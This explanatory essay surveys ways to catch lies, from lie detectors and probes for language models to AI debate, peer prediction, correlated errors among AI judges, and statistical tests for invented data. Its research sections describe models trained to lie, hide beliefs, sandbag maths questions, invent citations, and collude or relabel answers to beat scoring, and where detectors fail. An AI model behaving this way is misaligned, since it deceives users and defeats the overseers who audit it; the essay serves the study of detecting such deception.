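Suppose a model has just said that the Eiffel Tower is in London. The auditor asks a yes-or-no question from a fixed list of 48, records the answer, resets the conversation to just after the suspected lie, and asks the next question. None of the questions is about the Eiffel Tower. The list has 24 questions related to lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", and 10 about facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no clear answer, including one in an invented language.

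Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns the answers into 48 numbers, x₁ to x₄₈. The detector multiplies each by a weight and adds them up with a constant:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

It then converts the sum into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. It finds the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues used 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5, and set aside 30% of them for testing.

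The researchers reported the results as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They never refitted the detector's weights for a new setting.

| Source of the lies | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to lie, on new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
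| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in role-plays with a motive to lie | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

This result was remarkable for 2023, especially since GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying when asked directly whether it had just lied. The detector did worse on lies the model had not been instructed to tell. In one role-play, the model played a pet shop assistant selling a breed of dog prone to illness, and it told a buyer that the breed was known for "longevity and robust health". The factual questions were of little use in these scenarios, because an assistant lying about a dog has no reason to lie about unrelated facts. Replacing the model's yes-or-no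 answers with the probabilities it gave to each raised the detector's AUC from 0.42 to 0.74 on lies told to agree with users.

The detector compares a model's answers with those of known liars, and it works only if a new liar behaves like them. It is not strictly a consistency check, because no combination of answers proves that anything is false. No rule connects the Eiffel Tower's location with the right answer to a question in an invented language.

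The detector also seems to respond more to a readiness to lie again than to the lie itself. Its score was closely correlated with how often the model lied in its next answers (0.84 to 0.96, depending on the type of question), and a model that lied once and was then told to be truthful could escape detection. The detector did not flag every false statement as a lie, since it still gave a low probability of lying when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones.

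### Thirteen models with something to hide

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, gave this method a harder test. They compared four detectors on two kinds of lie.

For the first kind, they instructed 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or dishonestly. They used 64 prompts for honesty and 64 for lying, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is mildly surprising because one might expect those models' lies to be harder to detect.

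For the second kind, they trained 13 models to hide something. One type treated its user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied doing so. Others invented academic citations, promoted themselves, or avoided giving help that might harm animals. The training made the models lie without any instruction to do so in the conversation.

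One detector used 50 unrelated questions, following Pacchiardi and colleagues. Two were probes, which measure a model's internal activity instead of using its answers, although one took its measurement while the model answered "did you lie?" In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

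| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Part of the problem was the choice of threshold. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers (AUC 0.75), but at that threshold it classified them barely better than chance. To choose a better threshold, an auditor would need examples of the lies in question, and would then have little need for the detector.

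The detector that used unrelated questions was still close to chance when Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender into an instruction instead of training it into the model, so training alone does not explain the failure. Another reason is apparently that a model that keeps one secret and is otherwise honest answers differently from one instructed to lie about trivia.

The fourth detector, another AI model called GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model with the secret about gender would write in its chain of thought that it knew the user was female and should deny it, and then deny it, so a judge who can read that reasoning has little need to ask questions.

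But the researchers chose examples that favoured this judge. To be sure that the models were lying, they discarded every conversation in which the hidden belief did not show clearly in the reasoning. The 0.82 therefore measures how well a judge can find beliefs that another reader had already found in the same text. It is weak evidence of how well the judge would do with a model whose reasoning does not reveal the hidden belief.

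### How to know what a model believes

The psychologists in the lunch experiment knew who was lying because they had taken the others to the restaurant themselves. Researchers who test lie detectors on AI models have no equivalent way to know. A model trained to say that the sky is green may secretly believe that the sky is blue, may have come to believe that the sky is green, or may have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief either way. Its answer is the same in all three cases, though it is lying only in the first.

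Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this the main obstacle to progress. They focus mostly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. The owner could find out more by acting sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach.

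The same question arises for a model that assesses loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor missed. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag this model, because it may have been hiding its reasons or may only have learned to describe some people harshly.

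Role-play is another difficulty. A model that plays a dishonest pet shop assistant may be deceiving the customer or writing fiction on request. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe. An auditor who compares answers from separate conversations may then find a contradiction and correctly conclude that one answer was false, even though neither was a lie.

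Researchers can test whether a model holds a belief without asking about it, by setting tasks that depend on the belief. Cooney and colleagues asked their models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Across such tasks, the models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on their secret belief about the user's gender 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on the older Qwen 3.5. An earlier model from other researchers, which was supposed to believe that its user was female, assumed a man in 23% of cases. In a survey of seven families of such models, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Earlier results on those models, good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret.

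The translation task is itself a consistency check, since it compares what a model says about the user with how it writes for the user. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this points to a circularity, because researchers can prove that a test case is a lie only by detecting it some other way. The test cases therefore include only lies that were already detectable, and measured detection rates may overstate how well detectors catch the lies that matter most. They conclude that no current detector can justify a claim such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, but they think detectors could still be useful as one tool among several.

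### Cross-examination in AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than either, and only one can win. The method is meant to work without the judge knowing what the systems believe, as long as each can expose the other's mistakes and has an incentive to.

Beth Barnes and Christiano tried debates between people on physics problems and reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could do well by being vague. For example, a debater might say that a bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries. If the opponent shows that a queue of ten would overload it, the debater replies that the claim was about one lorry at a time. If the opponent objects that the bridge will have queues on it every morning, the debater goes back to talking as if the claim covered them. The claim is true for a single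 lorry but false for the queues the bridge has to carry, and the judge may lose track of which meaning the debater is using.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim, before anyone had mentioned queues. The opponent asks the copy whether the claim covers one lorry or ten. The copy doesn't know which attack is coming, so it can't pick the meaning that will be convenient later, and the opponent can hold the debater to the copy's answer. The opponent can also ask several copies, and if they disagree, the judge can see that the claim had no settled meaning.

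A human witness who has heard the argument can't forget it, so a lawyer has to get the commitment first and reveal the problem afterwards. The order doesn't matter with an AI system, because it can be reset to a point before it heard the argument. Resetting also prevents a debater from adjusting a later answer to fit its earlier ones, as an advisor with a memory can in the linearity test. In complexity theory, this extends what an auditor can check from PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which is at least as large and probably much larger.

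### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes position, but Barnes and Christiano soon found a way to cheat without doing so. In what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither side knows where it is.

Suppose the debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the candidates up to that limit into a million ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these million statements is false. The honest opponent can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't find a factor. To win, the opponent has to say which statement is false, which would mean factoring the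 number. A random challenge would succeed one time in a million.

Questioning earlier copies of the debater doesn't help, because they don't know where the factor is either and will defend every range consistently. The judge could accept any argument in which the opponent can't find a mistake, but then this argument would win. If the judge rejects all such arguments when they are long, honest debaters with long arguments will lose.

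Here the judge could run the quick test. The problem is worse when the opponent can't show its reason for doubt. A medical AI may have learned from millions of records that a treatment doesn't work, but still be unable to identify which of 500 plausible steps in the argument for the treatment is wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in their 2025 paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a question simple enough for the human to judge.

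In the example, the estimator can give each of the million statements a probability of 99.9999%. Together these estimates imply that about one statement is false, which is enough to reject a claim that needs them all to be true. The dishonest prover's argument relied on nobody knowing which range contains the factor. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't show that any of the estimates is wrong.

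Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under certain assumptions. The most important is stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. To see why stability is needed, suppose the number really is prime and an honest prover uses the same argument. A dishonest estimator can again give each statement a probability of 99.9999%. The correct probability is 100%, but the difference is too small for the prover to demonstrate, so the true claim fails as the false one did.

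An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds when every step is slightly in doubt. The human also has to answer the simple questions at the end reliably, and training has to produce debaters that play well, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. A better argument is available for prime numbers because mathematicians know how to write short proofs that a judge can check quickly. Nobody knows how many true claims in medicine or engineering have a stable enough argument.

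## Comparing advisors who are questioned separately

In a debate, each side hears the other and can adjust its answers accordingly. An auditor who questions advisors separately, as Daniel did with the elders, prevents this. A liar who doesn't know what the other advisor was asked has to give an answer that fits every question the other might have been asked.

### Two advisors and a map

Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so it takes four colours to give every pair of neighbours different colours. Suppose an advisor claims to have done it with three. An auditor who asks the advisor for the colours of just two countries can't expose the lie, because the advisor hears both questions and can name two different colours.

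An auditor can test two advisors in separate rooms with one pair of questions, asking each advisor for the colour of one country. Half the time, the auditor asks both about the same country, chosen at random, and their answers must match. The other half, the auditor asks about two different countries, also chosen at random, and their answers must differ. An advisor who is asked about Luxembourg can't tell which test the auditor is running.

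The advisors may agree on any plan beforehand. Their best plan is for both to use the same colouring, in which only one pair of neighbours shares a colour, such as red for Belgium and Luxembourg. They fail only if the auditor asks one about Belgium and the other about Luxembourg, which happens in one round in 12. If one advisor calls Luxembourg blue instead, they fail whenever the auditor asks both about Luxembourg, which happens in one round in eight. Even with the best plan, their chance of passing 100 rounds is about one in 6,000.

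Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this arrangement in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (1988) to get proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true, without relying on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. The advisors have unlimited computing power but can't communicate once the questions start. If a map can be coloured, they can agree beforehand on a new shuffle of the colours for each round. An auditor who asks only about neighbours, or about the same country twice, then sees random colours that differ for neighbours and match for the same country, and learns nothing else about the colouring.

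In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that the problems an auditor can check in this way are exactly those in NEXP, the class that can also be checked by cross-examining AI debaters. NEXP includes questions about colouring maps with more countries than anyone could list, as long as a short rule determines which ones are neighbours. If such a map had only one clash, random pairs of questions would almost never find it. In the proof, the advisors therefore work with an algebraic version of the colouring, in which any clash makes a certain total wrong, and the auditor checks that total with the sum-check protocol.

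A second advisor also fixes a weakness in the linearity test. An advisor who remembers earlier answers can pass the test by inventing two answers and giving their sum as the third. The auditor can ask the second advisor one of the three questions, picked at random. The second advisor doesn't know the other two questions, so the advisors can't coordinate an answer that depends on all three.

The advisors don't have to be rivals. They could be two copies of one AI model, provided that neither learns what the other was asked. The method works because no valid colouring of the four countries exists, so the advisors can't plan answers that fit every question. But two witnesses to a robbery can plan a false story that does fit. For claims like theirs, the auditor needs some other reason to expect that the advisors won't tell the same lie, and economists have looked for one in what the advisors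 want.

### Experts who want different things

Economists call advice "cheap talk" when the advisor gives up nothing by offering it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a single expert whose interests differ from the listener's won't reveal everything he knows.

A second expert can help even if he has the same bias. Suppose two builders know that a roof needs £10,000 of work, but each wants the client to spend £12,000. The client asks them separately and acts on the lower figure. If one says £10,000, the other gains nothing by saying £12,000, and would shrink the job by saying less than £10,000. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither builder can gain by changing his answer while the other keeps to his. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that an equilibrium in which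 the experts reveal everything always exists when their biases point in the same direction.

Questioning the builders separately matters because a second builder who hears the first say £12,000 can say the same, leaving both better off. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied experts who speak in turn. They found that consulting a second expert biased in the same direction never helps, but consulting one with the opposite bias always does, and a longer debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth.

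The lower-figure rule can fail when builders make honest mistakes. Suppose the client hears £10,000 and £12,000, and knows that builders sometimes misjudge a roof. If she believes both are honest, one has made a mistake, but she can't tell which, so her best estimate is about £11,000. Once the builders expect her to split the difference, each gains by exaggerating. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that when experts advise on a single quantity, even a tiny chance of error rules out any equilibrium that reveals everything. The client could avoid this problem by committing in advance to the lower figure, but she would then sometimes pay for too little work.

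Battaglini (2002) proves that the problem usually disappears when the experts advise on more than one quantity, however strong their biases. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a policymaker who has to divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One of her two analysts wants more for education than the facts justify, the other wants more for the military, and neither is biased about healthcare. She sets the education budget from the military enthusiast's report and the military budget from the education enthusiast's, and healthcare gets the rest. The education enthusiast can then only move money between the military and healthcare, where he wants what the policymaker wants, so he has no reason to lie.

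The policymaker asks each analyst only about the matter on which he is unbiased, rather than comparing the two reports. To do this, she has to know what each analyst wants.

She may still run into trouble because budgets can't be negative. Suppose she has £100 million, and one analyst truthfully says the military needs £30 million. If the other says education needs £80 million, the two reports can't both be right, but she doesn't know which is wrong. Whatever she then decides may suit the liar better than what she would have decided after an honest report. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the biases are large and point in different enough directions, no equilibrium reveals everything.

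### How a novice can choose between two experts

These models assume that both experts know the truth and that the listener knows their biases. A layperson often doesn't know whether the experts know the truth or what their biases are. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could still help: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials and other assessments of the two experts, their interests, and their past records.

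A novice can't judge most of the steps in an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't. An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 finding that 38% of cancer drug studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An expert's track record may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge today may become easy to check later. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens.

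Counting the experts on each side is less reliable. If expert X makes a claim and expert Y agrees, Goldman argues that Y adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is false)

If a disciple accepts 80% of his teacher's claims, whether they are true or false, his agreement adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of 1,000 disciples like him. If he accepts 80% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones, his agreement doubles the odds that a claim is true. He doesn't need to do his own experiments for this, since checking the teacher's reasons for errors may be enough.

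Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that disciples choose their teachers. If people tend to follow teachers who are usually right, a large following is some evidence for what the teacher says, even if no follower checks the claims. Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing!*, is more pessimistic than Goldman or Coady, and doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement.

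### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Goldman's condition requires the novice to know how Y behaves when X is wrong. Peer prediction asks for less. Economists developed it for surveys and product reviews, where nobody can verify the answers, and it pays each advisor according to how well their answer predicts somebody else's. One version of the score is

log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)

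Here Aₛ is the answer of the advisor being paid, and Aₜ is another advisor's answer. The probabilities are a third party's predictions of Aₜ, made with and without seeing Aₛ.

Suppose two mechanics separately inspect the gearboxes of 100 used cars. Both find a fault in 10 cars, only the first does in 15 cars, only the second does in another 15, and neither does in the remaining 60. The second mechanic therefore reports a fault in 25% of all the cars, 40% of those where the first found one, and 20% of the rest. The first mechanic's scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

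| First mechanic's report | Second reports a fault | Second reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.470 | ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.223 |
| No fault | ln(0.20 / 0.25) = −0.223 | ln(0.80 / 0.75) = 0.065 |

If the first mechanic finds a fault, he can expect 0.4 × 0.470 − 0.6 × 0.223, or about 0.05, from reporting it and about −0.05 from hiding it. If he finds no fault, he can expect 0.007 from saying so and −0.085 from lying. If the mechanics were paid simply for agreeing, the first would do better to hide a fault, because he knows that the second will probably report none.

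The two scores for a disagreement are the same, whichever mechanic reported the fault, because Bayes' rule makes Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) / Pr(Aₜ) equal to Pr(Aₛ | Aₜ) / Pr(Aₛ). The score gives each mechanic a reason to be honest before he answers, but the client can't use it to decide which mechanic to believe when they disagree.

### What if everybody lies in the same way?

Honesty is the best response to an honest colleague, but other equilibria exist. If the third party keeps using the same table, two mechanics who report a fault in every car will score 0.470 each time, while honest ones average 0.019. Neither liar would score higher by becoming honest while the other kept lying.

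The third party can prevent this by learning from the reports. If every car gets the answer "fault", the second report is completely predictable and the first mechanic scores zero. But if both mechanics say "fault" when they find none and "no fault" when they find one, the third party sees the same pattern as in honest reports with the words swapped. The mechanics then average 0.019, exactly what honest mechanics score.

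So a relabelling that all the advisors adopt scores as well as the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that this is unavoidable for a large class of payment rules that don't use prior knowledge of how likely the answers are. They also design a rule under which honesty earns strictly more than any equilibrium, other than a relabelling, in which everyone uses the same strategy. They consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) adds that it takes as much effort as telling the truth.

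According to *Carrot and Stick* (2024), a payment rule cannot distinguish relabelling from honesty without additional knowledge of the prior. Sometimes a rough idea of the prior is enough. The mechanics who swap "sound" and "faulty" will condemn 75% of the gearboxes, and a client who knows that most gearboxes are sound will be suspicious. A shared lie about one unusual car would be much harder to notice.

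### Small models that score large ones

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. The third party was also a language model, often a much smaller one. It read three earlier questions with answers from two students called Alice and Bob, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers compared the probability it gave to Bob's actual answer with the probability it gave without seeing Alice's. The answers came from different models or from copies of one model, and the questions covered 85 subjects.

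In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from an AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

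In some tests, some copies of a model answered honestly and others were told to be wrong but convincing. AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were five to 20 times their size. Peer prediction separated honest answers from deceptive ones better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the advisors were more than 100 times as large as the predictor. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

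The proposed explanation is that a capable predictor can work out the answer alone, so it gains little from seeing another advisor's answer. A weak predictor has to rely on what it sees, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one harms it more.

The results for individual questions are less consistent. Across 36 pairings of predictor and advisor, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller predictor was not always better. When the advisors were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a predictor of half a billion parameters, 44% with one of 3 billion, and 74% with one of 7 billion.

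The theory doesn't cover these comparisons either. As with the mechanics, a predictor with perfectly consistent probabilities would give two disagreeing advisors the same score for predicting each other. The method must therefore tell them apart in some other way, possibly through inconsistencies in the small model's own probabilities.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. An auditor who used the scores to choose an advisor on general knowledge would therefore often have chosen one of the less accurate models.

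### How far the guarantee goes

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the advisors and predictors share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any advisor a higher payoff. They call this assumption unrealistic, and also prove that when advisors' beliefs differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough advisors and predictors, all drawn independently from the same population.

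The theorem may require many advisors and predictors. Suppose that each question has four possible answers, that advisors' beliefs about how likely an answer is differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and that one advisor's answer can change the probability of another's by at most the same factor. To be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the theorem then requires about 1,500 advisors and 1,500 predictors. Fewer might work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

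Both theorems cover the case where one advisor lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four advisors with one, two or three deceivers. When the predictor was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the deceivers scored higher than the honest advisors once they made up half of the group. With a much smaller predictor of 360 million parameters, the honest advisors still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

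### Different models, same mistakes

Advisors can also give the same false answer without planning to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

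Correlated errors weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right 98% of the time when they agree. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They are then right only 92% of the time when they agree, so a shared answer is about four times as likely to be false.

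Adding more models to a panel adds little independent evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. By a standard formula, the panel is equivalent to about two independent judges.

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

One panel of nine judges was unanimously wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. With the same correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only 2.5 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when they voted unanimously. Pairs of judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore helped, but it didn't make the judges independent.

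Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Typical figures for human forecasters are between 0.1 and 0.3.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best advisor alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but an auditor who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which model to believe.

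An auditor can test models on questions with known answers to find ones that share fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating AI judges in a similar way, because the judges they studied overrated less accurate models that shared the judges' errors, especially models from the same company.

But tests like these measure honest errors, and models that make different mistakes may still tell the same lie if both have a reason to. Two copies of one model can do this without communicating, because each can predict the other's lie by considering what it would say itself. Separating them keeps each from learning what the other was asked, which is enough to expose a false claim about a map. To expose a lie that fits every question, the auditor needs advisors who would gain from different lies, like the policymaker's two analysts.

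## Statistical tests for invented numbers

An auditor can test a table of figures even when it is the only evidence, from a single advisor who answers no questions. Real measurements follow rules of arithmetic and chance that don't depend on the subject, and people who invent measurements often break those rules. Researchers have used such tests to investigate fraud in psychology, medicine and elections.

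### Averages that cannot exist

Suppose 28 people rate how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, using whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19. Brown and Heathers showed in *The GRIM test* (2016) that this average is impossible. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. A total of 145 gives an average of 145/28, which rounds to 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no total can give 5.19.

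GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". With 28 people, the average can only move in steps of 1/28, so only 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur. An average made up without thinking about this has about a 72% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance falls to 25%, but six made-up averages would all pass only 18% of the time. With 100 people or more, every average passes.

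Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology papers and found 71 they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind the 21 most worrying papers, and for nine they received data or enough detail to check. All nine contained errors, but the causes that Brown and Heathers describe were ordinary. One author had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, and others had misreported the number of participants or overlooked missing answers. The impossible averages in the 12 papers whose authors provided nothing may have had other causes.

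The auditor can also make a mistake. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found averages that seemed impossible for the number of men involved. The experimenters replied that each man's score combined two or three ratings, so the critic should have divided by the total number of ratings instead of the number of men. Some of the averages were possible with that larger divisor.

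A related test, GRIMMER, does the same for standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average.

### Recomputing a p-value

Scientific papers often print numbers that readers could work out from each other. Suppose two groups of 44 people have average scores of 5.36 and 4.77, with standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.22. To compare them, researchers divide the difference by a measure of how much it would vary by chance:

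t = (5.36 − 4.77) / √(1.18²/44 + 1.22²/44) = 0.59 / 0.256 = 2.31

Two groups of 44 give the test 44 + 44 − 2 = 86 degrees of freedom. Together, t and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, which is 0.02 here. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time.

A program called statcheck automates the last step. It searches a paper for test results in a standard format, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the printed one (Crone, 2025, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*). If a paper gave t = 1.91 with 86 degrees of freedom and p = 0.04, statcheck would flag the p-value, which should be 0.06. This error is major because it moves the result across 0.05, the threshold below which psychologists usually count a result as statistically significant. An error that leaves the result on the same side of the threshold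 is minor.

An auditor can also recalculate t from the printed averages. If 5.36 had been mistyped as 5.63 in the example, the result would be t = 3.36 instead of the reported 2.31, which would suggest a typing error.

Brown and Heathers are more suspicious when an impossible average agrees exactly with the reported t statistic. Researchers normally calculate t from unrounded data, so recalculating it from the rounded averages often gives a slightly different answer. An exact match could mean that the author made up the averages and typed them into an online calculator.

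### First digits and last digits

In many collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. According to Benford's law, the share that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀((d + 1) / d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and 4.6% with 9. A town growing at a steady rate fits this pattern because its population has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000, but has to grow by only a ninth to get from 9,000 to 10,000. The town therefore spends 6.6 times as long with a population that begins with 1 as with one that begins with 9.

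An auditor can compare the first digits in a set of accounts with the shares Benford's law predicts, but many honest numbers don't follow the law. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, lists the conditions for using it. The numbers must measure an amount of something, with a true zero, and range from about 1 to at least a million. They must also be free of any human preference for round numbers and of any cutoff at the high or low end. The heights of adults in centimetres fit the law badly, since nearly all of them begin with 1.

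Tests of last digits need weaker assumptions. If vote counts are large enough and vary enough between polling stations, each last digit should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits over others. *What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco, 2012) adds that they repeat digits too rarely and pair neighbouring digits, such as 3 and 4, too often. A random last digit will match the digit before it 10% of the time and be its neighbour 20% of the time, counting 9 and 0 as neighbours.

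Beber and Scacco found substantial evidence of manipulation in the presidential elections in Nigeria in 2003 and Senegal in 2007, both of which had drawn serious allegations of fraud. Their method detects only counts that officials made up. It would miss a stuffed ballot box, because officials who count false ballots correctly don't have to invent any digits.

### The dispute over Benford's law in elections

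Political scientist Walter Mebane proposed testing the second digits of vote counts, which average 4.187 under Benford's law. In 2006 he wrote that such tests showed "strong promise" as a standard tool for detecting fraud. In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (2011), Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook tried Benford tests on simulated elections, both fair and fraudulent. They also tried them on real elections that other investigations had found either full of fraud or probably clean. They concluded that the tests were right about as often as a coin toss.

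Mebane (2011), in *Comment on “Benford’s Law and the Detection of Election Fraud”*, replied that the simulation was bound to produce this result because it drew its random variation from normal distributions, whose second digits generally don't follow Benford's law even when nobody cheats. He had also designed his test for precincts, but the simulated precincts had 10,000 or 20,000 voters, far more than real ones, and the Ukrainian data were for whole counties.

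But Mebane agreed with his critics that an average other than 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. The averages for the 2000 and 2004 presidential votes in Los Angeles were far from that figure, and he wrote that no reasonable person believes massive fraud went unnoticed there. He suggested that tactical voting can shift the digits, so an auditor would first have to work out what the average should be in an honest election of the same kind. He called it an open question whether the tests are useful.

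The range of the numbers can also be too narrow for a Benford test. In polling-station results described by Atlas Obscura, the counts ran only from three to about 2,600. Some frauds would also leave the digits looking normal. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative American think tank, points out that switching a fixed percentage of votes from one candidate to another would almost certainly escape the test. If a candidate's counts follow Benford's law, they still follow it after every count is cut by a tenth.

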